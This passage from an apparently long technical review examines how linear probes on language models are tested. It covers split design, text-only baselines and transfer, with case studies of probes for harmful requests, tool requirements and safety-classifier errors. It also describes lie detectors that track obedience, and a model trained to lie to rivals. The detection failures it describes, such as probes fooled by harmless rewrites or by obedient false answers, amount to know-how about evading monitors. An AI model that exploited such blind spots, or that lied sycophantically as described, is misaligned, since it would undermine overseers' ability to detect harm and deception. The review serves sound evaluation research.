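| Also keep the test contexts out of training | Shared documents and questions | −0.003 |
| Keep the generator in training and measure the effect of matching the size | Displacement of other generators' answers | +0.001 |

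The context-disjoint design is the strictest test of whether the probe works on generators it wasn't trained on. The change for individual generators, averaged over five random splits, ranged from −0.018 to +0.013. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't need training data from a generator to work on it, and that a large loss wasn't being masked by shared contexts.

The −0.003 is the change in the probe's score from leaving out the generator when the training and test contexts are already separate. It doesn't measure how much shared contexts raise the score, because neither probe in that comparison had trained on the test contexts. Rathmayr and colleagues conclude that leaving out a generator lowers the score by at most about 0.02, since the differences between generators are too large to show that it has no effect. All six generators date from 2023, so a newer model with a different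 style might be harder for the probe.

The design probably also limits how much the probe can gain from shared contexts. The probe doesn't use the vectors for the documents and the question, which are the same for every answer to a given prompt, although the answer's vectors can still contain some information about them. The six generators' error rates range from 9.3% of answers for GPT-4 to 55.8% for Mistral, so answers to the same prompt often have different labels.

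The probe can still benefit from telling the generators apart. When Rathmayr and colleagues computed AUROC separately for each generator and averaged the results, the probe with the largest observer scored 0.857, compared with 0.894 on all the answers together. The second score is higher partly because Mistral's answers are more likely to be wrong than GPT-4's. Like the within-question AUROC, the separate scores remove that advantage without changing the split.

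## Text-only baselines and transfer tests for probes on large language models

It is fairly easy to keep all the questions about one person on the same side of a split, but almost impossible to do this for every word when each example is a whole prompt. If a researcher divides the vocabulary in half at random and a typical prompt contains ten different content words, the chance that all ten are in the same half is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰. Only about 0.2% of the prompts could be kept, even with words like "how" and "the" allowed on both sides. A prompt also has no single target word to hold out, because its label applies to the whole text.

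Researchers therefore let the words overlap and check for their influence in other ways. They compare the probe with a text-only baseline, a classifier that gets word or character counts but nothing from the network. Alternatively, they test the probe on prompts whose words are associated with the wrong label.

### What a text-only baseline measures

The usual baseline is a logistic regression on TF-IDF features, which count the words in a prompt and give less weight to words that occur in most prompts. Both classifiers train and test on the same examples, and the result of interest is the probe's lead:

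lead = probe's score − best text-only score

If a probe beats a word-count baseline, this shows only that the label is easier to read from the network's vectors than from word counts, because the network computes those vectors from the same text.

A probe's lead over a text-only baseline can differ a lot between properties of the same prompts. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and probed the vector it computed just before answering. One probe predicted whether a question was about something after the model's training data ended. It scored 98.2%, but text features alone reached 95.2%, because nearly every such question names a year. The lead was 2.4 points for predicting whether the answer would be correct, and 7.4 points for predicting whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. Kazei warns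 against reading much into small leads, since the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four classifiers.

Researchers can also try to write the data so that individual words reveal little about the label. For *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), Claude agents wrote pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, and the researchers counted how often each word appeared in only one request of a pair. Some words still predicted the label. For example, 13,896 more pairs had "never" only in the harmful request than only in the harmless one, while 14,815 more had "own" only in the harmless request than only in the harmful one. A text-only baseline is therefore useful even with matched pairs. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) uses both, scoring a text-only classifier on how well it ranks each attack above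 a matched clean example.

### A critique of probes for harmful requests

Developers want to use probes to detect harmful requests because probes take little compute, and earlier studies had reported nearly perfect accuracy. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested such probes on other datasets, using seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe took the last-layer vector of a prompt's last token as input and learned to separate the harmful requests in one dataset from the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca dataset.

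The table gives the range of per cent accuracy across the seven models. Each of the three new datasets contains only harmful or only harmless prompts.

| Harmful training data | Held-out prompts from the training datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

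A score of 0% on HarmBench means the probe classified every harmful request as harmless. A badly placed threshold could cause this even if the probe ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. But six of the seven probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the HarmBench prompts, so their ranking must have been poor too. A likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that had only learned to tell questions from commands would do very well on the training datasets and then fail in this way.

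Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. These scored between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%, on held-out prompts from the training datasets. The datasets are evidently easy to separate by their words, but the probes may have relied on something else, since two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways.

In a more direct test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each request but kept its grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had scored at least 98.6% on the original data scored 8 to 37% on the rewritten prompts.

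The paper describes these low scores inconsistently, once as a loss of the ability to distinguish harmful from harmless text and once, in a table caption, as "high accuracy". The scores make sense if the correct label for a rewritten prompt is "harmless", which is also how Wang and colleagues interpret their follow-up experiment. On that reading, the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless rewrites as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%.

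This is good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. That phrasing appeared only in harmful requests in their training data, so nothing in training penalized using it. The probes also reacted to individual words, flagging 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a set of requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process.

Other design choices made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers classified only 23 to 46% of AdvBench correctly. A logistic regression and a small multilayer perceptron failed on the rewritten prompts much as the original classifier had. Models without instruction tuning gave similar results. Wang and colleagues say that instruction-tuned models did slightly better on new data, but in their figures the untuned version scored higher in two of the three pairs.

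When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time. The models could therefore distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but the probes had not detected this difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm", but their experiments only support a claim about probes trained on one harmful dataset and one harmless one that differ in style as well as in harmfulness.

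### The same alarming words in both classes

A probe might do better if alarming words didn't predict the label in its training data. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest itself. Besides its 250 harmless prompts, XSTest has 200 harmful ones with the same alarming words, such as "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos held out one type of harmless prompt at a time, or two closely related types, together with the harmful counterparts. Because the alarming words appeared in both harmless and harmful prompts, a probe couldn't succeed by associating each word with one label.

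Tsatsos then tested the probes on OR-Bench, a separate collection of 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 that sound harmful but aren't. The text-only baseline in the table uses sequences of three to five characters, which worked better than whole words.

| Classifier | AUROC on XSTest | AUROC on OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B probe | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
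| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-14B probe | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B probe | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |
| Text only | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |

On XSTest, all four probes clearly beat the text-only baseline. On OR-Bench, their lead ranges from 0.20 for the largest model to 0.03 for Llama, which could be due to chance. The probes flagged 59 to 81% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they are useful, but they also flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Tsatsos says this "partly reproduces" the critique, which seems right.

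The same experiment shows that accuracy at a fixed threshold can be misleading. A threshold that catches 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest catches 19 to 34% of those in OR-Bench, although the probes still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones more often than not. Some of the sharp drop in accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench may also come from a threshold that doesn't transfer, but we can't tell how much because Wang and colleagues don't report AUROC.

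A probe that ranks requests well within pairs may still have no usable threshold. Suppose it gives a harmful request about explosives a score of 0.9 and a harmless one 0.7, while a harmful request about lock-picking gets 0.5 and a harmless one 0.3. The harmful request scores higher in both pairs, but any threshold that catches both harmful requests also blocks the harmless one about explosives. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports this problem for matched requests on five models. Probes that separated broad collections of harmful and harmless prompts well still blocked legitimate work on the same topics or missed harmful requests.

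### Misleading words in requests for tools

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, did not set out to answer the critique, but they tested whether probes follow words when the words mislead. Their probes predict what a request requires of an AI agent with access to tools. Each request has three labels:

- **Source:** whether the agent needs information from outside the request and the model's own knowledge.
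- **Transformation:** whether it must process the information, for example by calculating or comparing.
- **World effect:** whether it must change something, such as a booking.

Each label had its own linear probe, trained on 1,600 requests using the vector of the last prompt token. One text-only baseline used single words and word pairs, and a second added short character sequences. A third used E5, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors, so it used more than word counts.

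On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5 to 94.8% of the time, depending on the model. The text-only baselines were right 83.3 to 86.0% of the time, so most of these requests can be labeled correctly from their wording alone.

The harder test has 220 requests, each written to suggest a wrong answer for one of the three labels. In one, the user writes that a report called "Current Stock" contains 44 USB-C cables, then asks for the number of cables. The title suggests that the model needs to look up live stock levels, but the answer is in the request. Each of the first three columns gives accuracy for one label on the requests written to mislead about it. The last column gives the share of all 220 requests with all three labels right.

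| Classifier | Source | Transformation | World effect | All three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words and word pairs | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 38.6 |
| Words and character sequences | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence vectors | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B probe | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 60.45 |

The Llama probe's lead over the best baseline grew from 8 to 22 points, and probes on the other three models gave similar results, with 58.2 to 62.3% of requests fully correct. The probes therefore used something that these baselines missed. Misleading requests also lowered the probes' accuracy. The Llama probe scored 34 points lower than on the ordinary test and was wrong about a third of the time on requests that mislead about transformation.

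Its best result, on world effect, is the least informative about meaning. The researchers assign this label using only the literal verbs in a request, so "find a hotel" is labelled as having no effect on the world even if the user intends to book one. A probe could therefore do very well by recognising verbs in context. The test may also favour language models a little, because GPT-5 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 5 screened out those it classified as ambiguous.

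### Predicting a safety classifier's mistakes

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, cite the critique and repeat its comparison of probes with word counts, but for a different property. They studied three safety classifiers, which are language models that judge whether a prompt and its response are safe. A probe takes the classifier's internal vector as input and predicts whether the classifier's verdict conflicts with a written policy, as GPT-5-Nano applies that policy. If the probe predicts that a conflict is more likely than not, the system reverses the verdict. "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts have separate probes because the two kinds of error are different.

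Their main measure is the share of unsafe items missed by the classifier that the probe catches. Across the six combinations of three classifiers and two datasets, probes on internal vectors caught 29 to 81% of these items, while probes on TF-IDF features of the same text caught 7 to 56%. The internal-vector probes caught more in every combination, by at least 21.6 points. They also caught 10 to 48 points more than probes given only the classifier's confidence.

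Some features of the comparison put the text-only probe at a disadvantage. The classifier has already caught many of the items with obviously harmful wording, so the ones it missed are probably hard to detect from words. The share caught also depends on how readily a probe reverses the classifier's verdicts, and a cautious text-only probe would catch few items even if it ranked them well. Sandoval and Topcu also tuned the regularisation for the internal vectors but used a fixed setting for the text. Still, these choices alone would not easily explain a gap of more than 20 points in all six combinations.

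Together with the results on tool requests, this is evidence against the idea that linear probes can learn only superficial patterns. It also shows that word counts don't match probes on every property. But neither experiment tested a probe for harmful requests, and Sandoval and Topcu say they did not reproduce that part of the critique. The experiments therefore don't refute the failures measured on HarmBench, AdvBench and the harmless rewrites, and the high rate of false alarms on OR-Bench is further evidence of the same weakness.

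### Transfer between kinds of truth and lying

A probe can beat every text-only baseline and still track the wrong property. Suppose that in the training data, a model nearly always follows its instructions when it tells the truth and breaks them when it doesn't. A probe could then learn to detect obedience instead of truth. Because obedience doesn't depend on particular words, the probe would also work on new vocabulary and could even pass a word-disjoint split. To expose the error, researchers need test data in which the model sometimes tells the truth while breaking its instructions, or follows them without telling the truth.

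Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested how well truth probes transfer between different kinds of truth. They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and moral judgements. They added two datasets about lying:

- **Sycophantic lying:** The model answers a science or mathematics question, then gets it again from a supposed expert who prefers another answer. It counts as lying if it switches to the expert's answer.
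- **Expectation-inverted lying:** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement counts as a lie because it breaks the user's expectation.

On Llama 3.3 70B, logistic regression probes had an AUROC above 0.95 when trained and tested on the same dataset. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth also worked well on the others, but scored only about 0.55 on the two lying datasets. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one.

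Because the labels for expectation-inverted lying are unusual, a probe that perfectly detected literal truth would score 0 on it, while one that perfectly detected whether the statement met the user's expectation would score 1. The truth probes scored 0.55, which is close to neither. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its output would give about 0.72, so it had learned something related to literal truth.

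Because of the inverted labels, the joint probe has to rank true statements as more honest in most datasets and false ones as more honest when the model pretends to be dishonest, so it can't be relying on literal truth alone. The experiment shows that one linear direction can fit all these labels, but the probe was trained on every kind of lie it was tested on. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade a broadly trained detector.

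They explain the differences in transfer by comparing the weights w_A and w_B of two probes:

similarity = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test vectors, which describes how much they vary in each direction. This measure predicted AUROC on other datasets with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. The formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so the result is not very surprising. A probe is likely to transfer well if its scores agree with those of a probe trained for the new dataset. Training that second probe requires labelled examples from the new dataset, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it in advance.

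Ying and colleagues also found many directions that predict truth, some on all the datasets and others on just one. After they removed the more general directions, new probes could still be accurate on the dataset they were trained on but were close to chance on the others. A high score on one dataset therefore doesn't show whether a probe has found a general direction or one specific to that dataset.

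Training a model as a chat assistant may make transfer harder. Probes trained on four of the types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying with both the original 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 with the chat versions. On Qwen models, a similar change appeared only with stronger regularisation of the probes.

### Role-play and obedience

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied models that play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, covering 15 characters with about 100 questions each. For every question, a model gave a correct answer as a normal assistant and a false one in character.

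They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe it. This is nearly the opposite of the rule for expectation-inverted lying, which counts a false statement as honest if the user asked for one. No probe could satisfy both definitions, so some transfer failures reflect a difference in what the probe is supposed to detect.

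In the basic version of the data, the system prompt gives the label away, because every false answer follows a character's prompt and every correct one follows the assistant's. von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's prompt. They then built three tests in which truth conflicts with a related concept:

- **Likelihood:** Earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the model finds the false answer more likely.
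- **Persona belief:** The system prompt describes a character who privately believes something false but may or may not say it.
- **Compliance:** The correct answer breaks a formatting instruction and the false one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model answers "(13)" or "[11]".

The table gives AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B for five linear probes based on earlier work and for the researchers' new one.

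| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
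| Replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All five earlier probes score well when the system prompt reveals the label. When both answers have the same prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe's AUROC falls to 0.328, so it usually scores the false answer as more honest. On the harder compliance test, its AUROC is 0.032, so it scores the false but obedient answer as more honest about 97% of the time.

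A link between truth and obedience in the training data explains this pattern better than memorised vocabulary does. The probe for true and false statements, for example, was trained on sentences about cities and Spanish words, which have little in common with sums in brackets. Its score can't simply reflect how likely each answer was either, since it scored 1.000 when the false answer was likelier.

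Obedience doesn't explain all the failures. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the system prompt did worst on the compliance test, but it did best of the earlier probes when both answers came after the character's prompt. The correct answer there is the disobedient one, so a probe that always favoured obedience should have failed there too. The model may represent following a formatting rule and staying in character differently.

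The new probe's training data includes questions with an order to answer incorrectly, so that the false answer both follows the order and is likely. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are therefore intended, as its designers acknowledge. Its score of 0.976 on characters is more impressive because it was not trained on any of them. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models, whether the two answers followed separate prompts or the same one.

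On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably related concepts they have not yet identified.

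## Telling memorisation from ordinary difficulty

A probe's accuracy can fall under a harder split even if the probe never relied on memorised labels. The split may leave less training data, or produce a test set with rarer words, different label proportions or an unfamiliar kind of text. Each of these explanations can be tested with a separate control.

| Explanation for the drop | What happened | Control |
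|---|---|---|
| Lost memorisation | The probe can't recall labels for the test words | Score the same items with and without their words in training |
| Less training data | The split discarded many examples | Cut an ordinary training set to the same size at random |
| Harder test items | The test words are rare or ambiguous | Train on the full data and test on the same hard items |
| Changed label proportions | The test set has, say, fewer nouns | Compare the proportions, or use a measure that doesn't depend on them |
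| Change of domain | The test texts differ in topic, style or period | Train a text-only classifier to tell the two sides apart |

These controls work only if the split is the only thing that changes. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, the evaluation method changed too. A harder split also doesn't always lower probe performance. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes to detect errors in reasoning traces, using several versions of each problem. Keeping all versions of a problem on one side of the split changed AUROC by at most 0.003 on each of five models.

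### Dividing up a 25-point drop

In this invented example, a part-of-speech probe scores 95% under a random split and 70% under a harder one that keeps the test words out of training. A probe trained on the full data, including the test words, scores 85% on the same hard items. Randomly cutting the full training data to the size of the restricted set lowers accuracy by one more point, to 84%.

| Change | Accuracy | Points lost | Likely cause |
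|---|---|---|---|
| From ordinary to hard test items, with full training | 95% to 85% | 10 | Harder items |
| From full training to a smaller random sample | 85% to 84% | 1 | Less training data |
| From the random sample to the restricted training set | 84% to 70% | 14 | Possibly lost memorisation |

Losing the stored labels for the test words can therefore explain at most about 14 of the 25 points. Kunz and Kuhlmann ran both controls for their extrapolation splits.

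The 14 points could also arise because the restricted training set lacks a whole pattern that the hard items require, such as verbs used as nouns. To check, the researcher could swap in examples of that pattern that use other words. If accuracy rises to 84%, the probe needed examples of the pattern, not those particular words. If it stays at 70%, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

The 14 points also don't measure how much of the original 95% came from memorisation. Even with full training, a probe that has memorised "run" as a verb labels its common verb uses correctly and its noun uses incorrectly. Some of the ten points attributed to harder items may therefore come from memorised labels that are wrong for those items.

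The most direct test of memorisation compares a probe's accuracy on one item with and without that item in training, so the item's difficulty cancels out. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, uses this definition:

memorisation of i = E[accuracy on i, with i in training] − E[accuracy on i, with i left out]

E is the average over training runs. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) estimates that measuring this separately for each of n examples, with a standard deviation of σ, takes about n/σ² trained models, or 100,000 models for 1,000 examples and a σ of 0.1. The paper instead trains on many random subsets of one fixed size and compares the runs that included an example with those that didn't. This also keeps the amount of training data constant, and probes are small enough to make it practical.

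To test whether a probe has memorised a word's label, a researcher would have to remove every example of that word from the training data, because any remaining example could supply the label. The Prague group applies the same idea to many words at once, using matched sets of seen and unseen words.

### Applying the other controls

A researcher can also keep the restricted training set and change the test data. *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation* (2023) did this for hate speech. Its classifiers performed poorly on the hard split's test set, but on independent test data they did about as well as classifiers trained and tested on a random split. The restricted training data was evidently good enough for learning the general task. This control doesn't show whether the hard items are hard for every classifier or only for those trained without similar examples,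 so the researcher still needs the full-training control.

Matching the number of training examples may not be enough when the examples come in groups. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) reports on classifiers trained to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone sensors. When individual records were split at random, the error rate was about 2% however many people were included. With the people themselves split into two halves, the error rate fell from 27% with two people to 9% with thirty.

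The gap between the splits shrank from about 25 points to about seven as the number of people increased. With two people, the classifier under the stricter split learned from only one person, and more data from that person could not have shown it how others walk. A fair control for training size has to match the number of people as well as the number of records.

Chance differences between the two sides can also produce a gap. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) checks for this by reassigning its examples at random 1,000 times, keeping the group sizes the same. If c of the n random splits show an effect at least as large as the real one, then

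p = (c + 1)/(n + 1)

With no such split among 1,000, p is about 0.001. The paper used this method to test the delay between two groups of examples in reaching 80% accuracy, but it would work equally well for a drop in a probe's score.

Label proportions are easy to check. Suppose 60% of the test words are nouns under one split and 40% under another. A probe that labels every unfamiliar word a noun then loses 20 points on those words without having learned anything different. The total variation distance measures such changes:

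TVD = ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k and q_k are the shares of label k on the two sides. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) found distances of at most 0.056 between its splits, too small to matter much.

The problem is most extreme when a held-out group has only one label. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tested probes for malicious prompts by holding out one dataset at a time, and 22 of these datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign. A probe that flags everything scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Some of that spread probably comes from thresholds that suit one label better than the other. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also lower on held-out datasets. The best probe averaged 0.918 on them, compared with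 0.998 on familiar ones.

A researcher can check for a change of domain by training a classifier to predict, from the text alone, which side of the split an example comes from. *Excess Separability* (2026) did this for datasets used to test whether a language model has memorised its training text. On WikiMIA, which separates texts by date, the classifier was about 86% accurate without querying the model. On two parts of the Pile, a large text collection, it could not distinguish training data from validation data. A drop in probe accuracy on a split like WikiMIA's could therefore reflect new topics and vocabulary. For a word-disjoint split, the researcher would have to hide the target words first, because the split is defined by those words and they would identify the side.

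### The case against random splits

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, argue that random splits overestimate how well systems will perform on new data, even data from similar sources. They compared random splits with two kinds of biased split on seven language tasks. One kind puts the longest sentences in the test set. The other, which they call adversarial, is chosen to make the test set as different as possible from the training data. They then tested the same kinds of system on newly sampled texts.

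Two of the tasks used linear probes on BERT's sentence vectors. In one, the probe identifies which word from a fixed list a sentence contains, and in the other it detects whether someone has swapped two neighbouring words. To compare test sets with different label proportions, Søgaard and colleagues report error reduction:

r = (p_s − p_b)/(1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the system's score and p_b is the score from random guessing, so r is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect system. The test set of the rare-word split in the table consists of the sentences that contain the rarest words.

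| Test data | Which word occurs | Swapped words |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.527 | 0.808 |
| Longest sentences | 0.232 | 0.695 |
| Adversarial split | 0.250 | 0.706 |
| Rare words | 0.339 | 0.731 |
| New samples | 0.279 | 0.450 |

The random split overestimated performance on both tasks. Across all seven tasks, its mean squared error in predicting scores on new samples was 0.030, compared with 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the adversarial split. Søgaard and colleagues recommend testing on several independent samples, or on several biased splits if that isn't possible.

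A random split can also mislead researchers about which system is better. Removing one component from a part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 under a random split but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text.

The two probing tasks account for almost 90% of the random splits' squared error. On the other five tasks, the mean squared error from the published figures is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.004 for adversarial splits and 0.009 for length splits. The evidence that biased splits are more realistic therefore comes mostly from the probing tasks, and even there the biased splits greatly overestimated accuracy on swapped words.

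The new samples for the probes may also come from a different domain. The original sentences came from the Toronto Book Corpus and the new ones from Project Gutenberg, whose books are mostly much older. Søgaard and colleagues treat the two sources as similar. They checked how easily a classifier could tell their new text from the old, but they report figures for newspaper articles, not books.

### A worst-case split answers a different question

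A random split estimates how well a probe will do on more data of the same kind, while an adversarial split estimates how well it will do on data chosen to be unlike its training data. Both estimates are valid, but a researcher can easily use one where the other is needed.

Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, tested both strategies in 19 languages on the task of dividing words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "-s". They first set aside "new" data, either at random or adversarially, and then split the rest both ways. The table shows, for four models, how far the average F1 on each split's own test set was above or below the F1 on the new data.

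| New data | Random split | Adversarial split |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | No difference | 0.03 to 0.08 too low |
| Chosen adversarially | 0.14 to 0.17 too high | 0.07 to 0.10 too high |

Each strategy gave the better estimate when the new data had been chosen in the same way, which is close to true by construction. Liu and Dorr had no texts from other domains, so we can't tell from the experiment which kind of new data a researcher should expect. Models trained on adversarial splits did worse on both kinds, probably because the splits had removed useful examples from training. A developer who uses a hard split to evaluate a monitor should therefore consider retraining the monitor on all the data before using it.

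Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object more strongly to test sets built to make models fail. They argue that such tests guarantee low scores but obscure the ability researchers want to measure. Selecting only the examples a model gets wrong can also remove whole phenomena the model already handles well. Their main target is adversarial data collection, but the objection also applies well to splits based on a probe's own loss. It applies less to a word-disjoint split, which removes a specific shortcut and is made without using the probe's errors.

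Saeb and colleagues argue that the right split depends on the intended use. A system that diagnoses new patients should be tested on new people, while one that follows a known patient can learn from that patient's past records and should be tested on later ones. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017), Little accepts that recognising people can distort results but doubts that splitting by person always solves the problem, because removing a person from the training data can remove part of the pattern a classifier needs. A drop in accuracy may therefore be due to underfitting. Varoquaux adds that changing the split can measure the effect of an unwanted cue but can't remove it.

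### Why failure doesn't show that information is missing

A probe may fail a harder test because two properties always coincided in its training data and it learned the wrong one. Jayabahu (2026) built a game to show this in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on ally trials gets identical labels for the true bit and the answer the game prescribes, so its training data can't determine which one it learns. On rival trials, the two labels are always opposite.

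Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained to read the true bit on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 for the true bit on the same vectors, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The prescribed answer on rival trials is the opposite of the true bit, and reversing the labels turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a, so the ally-trained probes scored 0.994 as detectors of the prescribed answer.

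The second set of probes had about twice as much training data, including labelled rival trials, and Jayabahu did not compare the two sets with equal amounts. However, a shortage of data alone would normally push a probe towards 0.5, not towards an almost perfectly reversed ranking. A more serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. When an instruction-following version of Gemma had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which makes simple copying less likely in that case.

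You can't tell which property a probe has learned from good results on familiar data. Jayabahu trained two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different version of the prompt. On one of those versions, both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

As with the lie detectors that tracked obedience, a word-disjoint split would not have helped. The researcher needs training examples in which the two labels differ. If a probe fails to transfer, it also helps to train a new one on the new condition and test it on separate examples from that condition. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a probe trained on another version of the game scored 0.282, while newly trained probes reached 1.000, so the information was there but the old probe did not extract it.

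### Holding out the wrong unit

A split can also look strict but be too easy. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a text classifier, not a probe, meant to judge how urgently patients need care from their messages in Kinyarwanda. A program generated a million messages by combining a small set of symptom phrases with different openings, times and closing lines. The symptom phrase determined each message's urgency label.

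One test set held out "families" of messages, so no family appeared in both the training and test data. No test message exactly matched a training message either. But families could share phrases, and all 114,321 test messages used a phrase that was also in training. A classifier could have scored well by recalling each phrase's label. The project's records listed this overlap from the start, but the developers had looked only at the counts of shared families and exact matches, which were both zero.

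A later version held out phrases, and Bayizere found a subtler overlap. Most symptoms had two phrasings with the same label, one for the patient and one for a relative. In 60 of 61 cases (a count no saved script reproduces), the two phrasings were in separate groups, so a split could put one in the training set and the other in the held-out set. Automatic text comparison could miss these pairs because the phrasings often began differently and used different verb forms. Bayizere solved the problem by using the authors' list of which phrases described which symptom. Researchers should hold out whatever determines the label, and identifying it may require knowing how the data were made.

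### Few groups and the choice of layer

Holding out the right unit can leave very few independent test cases. A test set in the KinyaMed project had 17,942 messages but only nine different symptom sentences. If the messages were independent, an accuracy of 85% would have a standard error of about 0.3 points. If all messages built on the same sentence succeed or fail together, the test set has only nine independent cases, and the standard error is about 12 points. A 14-point drop would then be weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

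In *Investigating data partitioning strategies for crosslinguistic low-resource ASR evaluation*, Liu, Spence and Prud'hommeaux (2022) found that the word error rate in speech recognition varied by about 13 points in Iban and 55 in Fongbe, depending on which speaker they held out. The average over all speakers was close to the result of a random split. They conclude that random splits are more reliable for small datasets. But a random split can't show whether a system depends on knowing the speaker. They could see that knowing the speaker made little difference here, on average, only because they held out each speaker in turn.

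To plan for this uncertainty, researchers can use the method in *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which uses a small pilot study to estimate how many more examples are needed to distinguish two probing set-ups. With grouped data, they should also count the groups, because more examples from the same nine sentences add little.

Having few groups also makes it risky to reinterpret scores below chance. Some researchers replace an accuracy a with the larger of a and 1 − a, since a reversed probe still carries information. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) simulated a probe with no information and found that this correction raised its average accuracy from 0.500 to 0.656 with seven folds and to 0.572 with thirty. The average rises because the correction flips scores that fall below 0.5 by chance, and scores tend to stray further from 0.5 when there are fewer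 folds.

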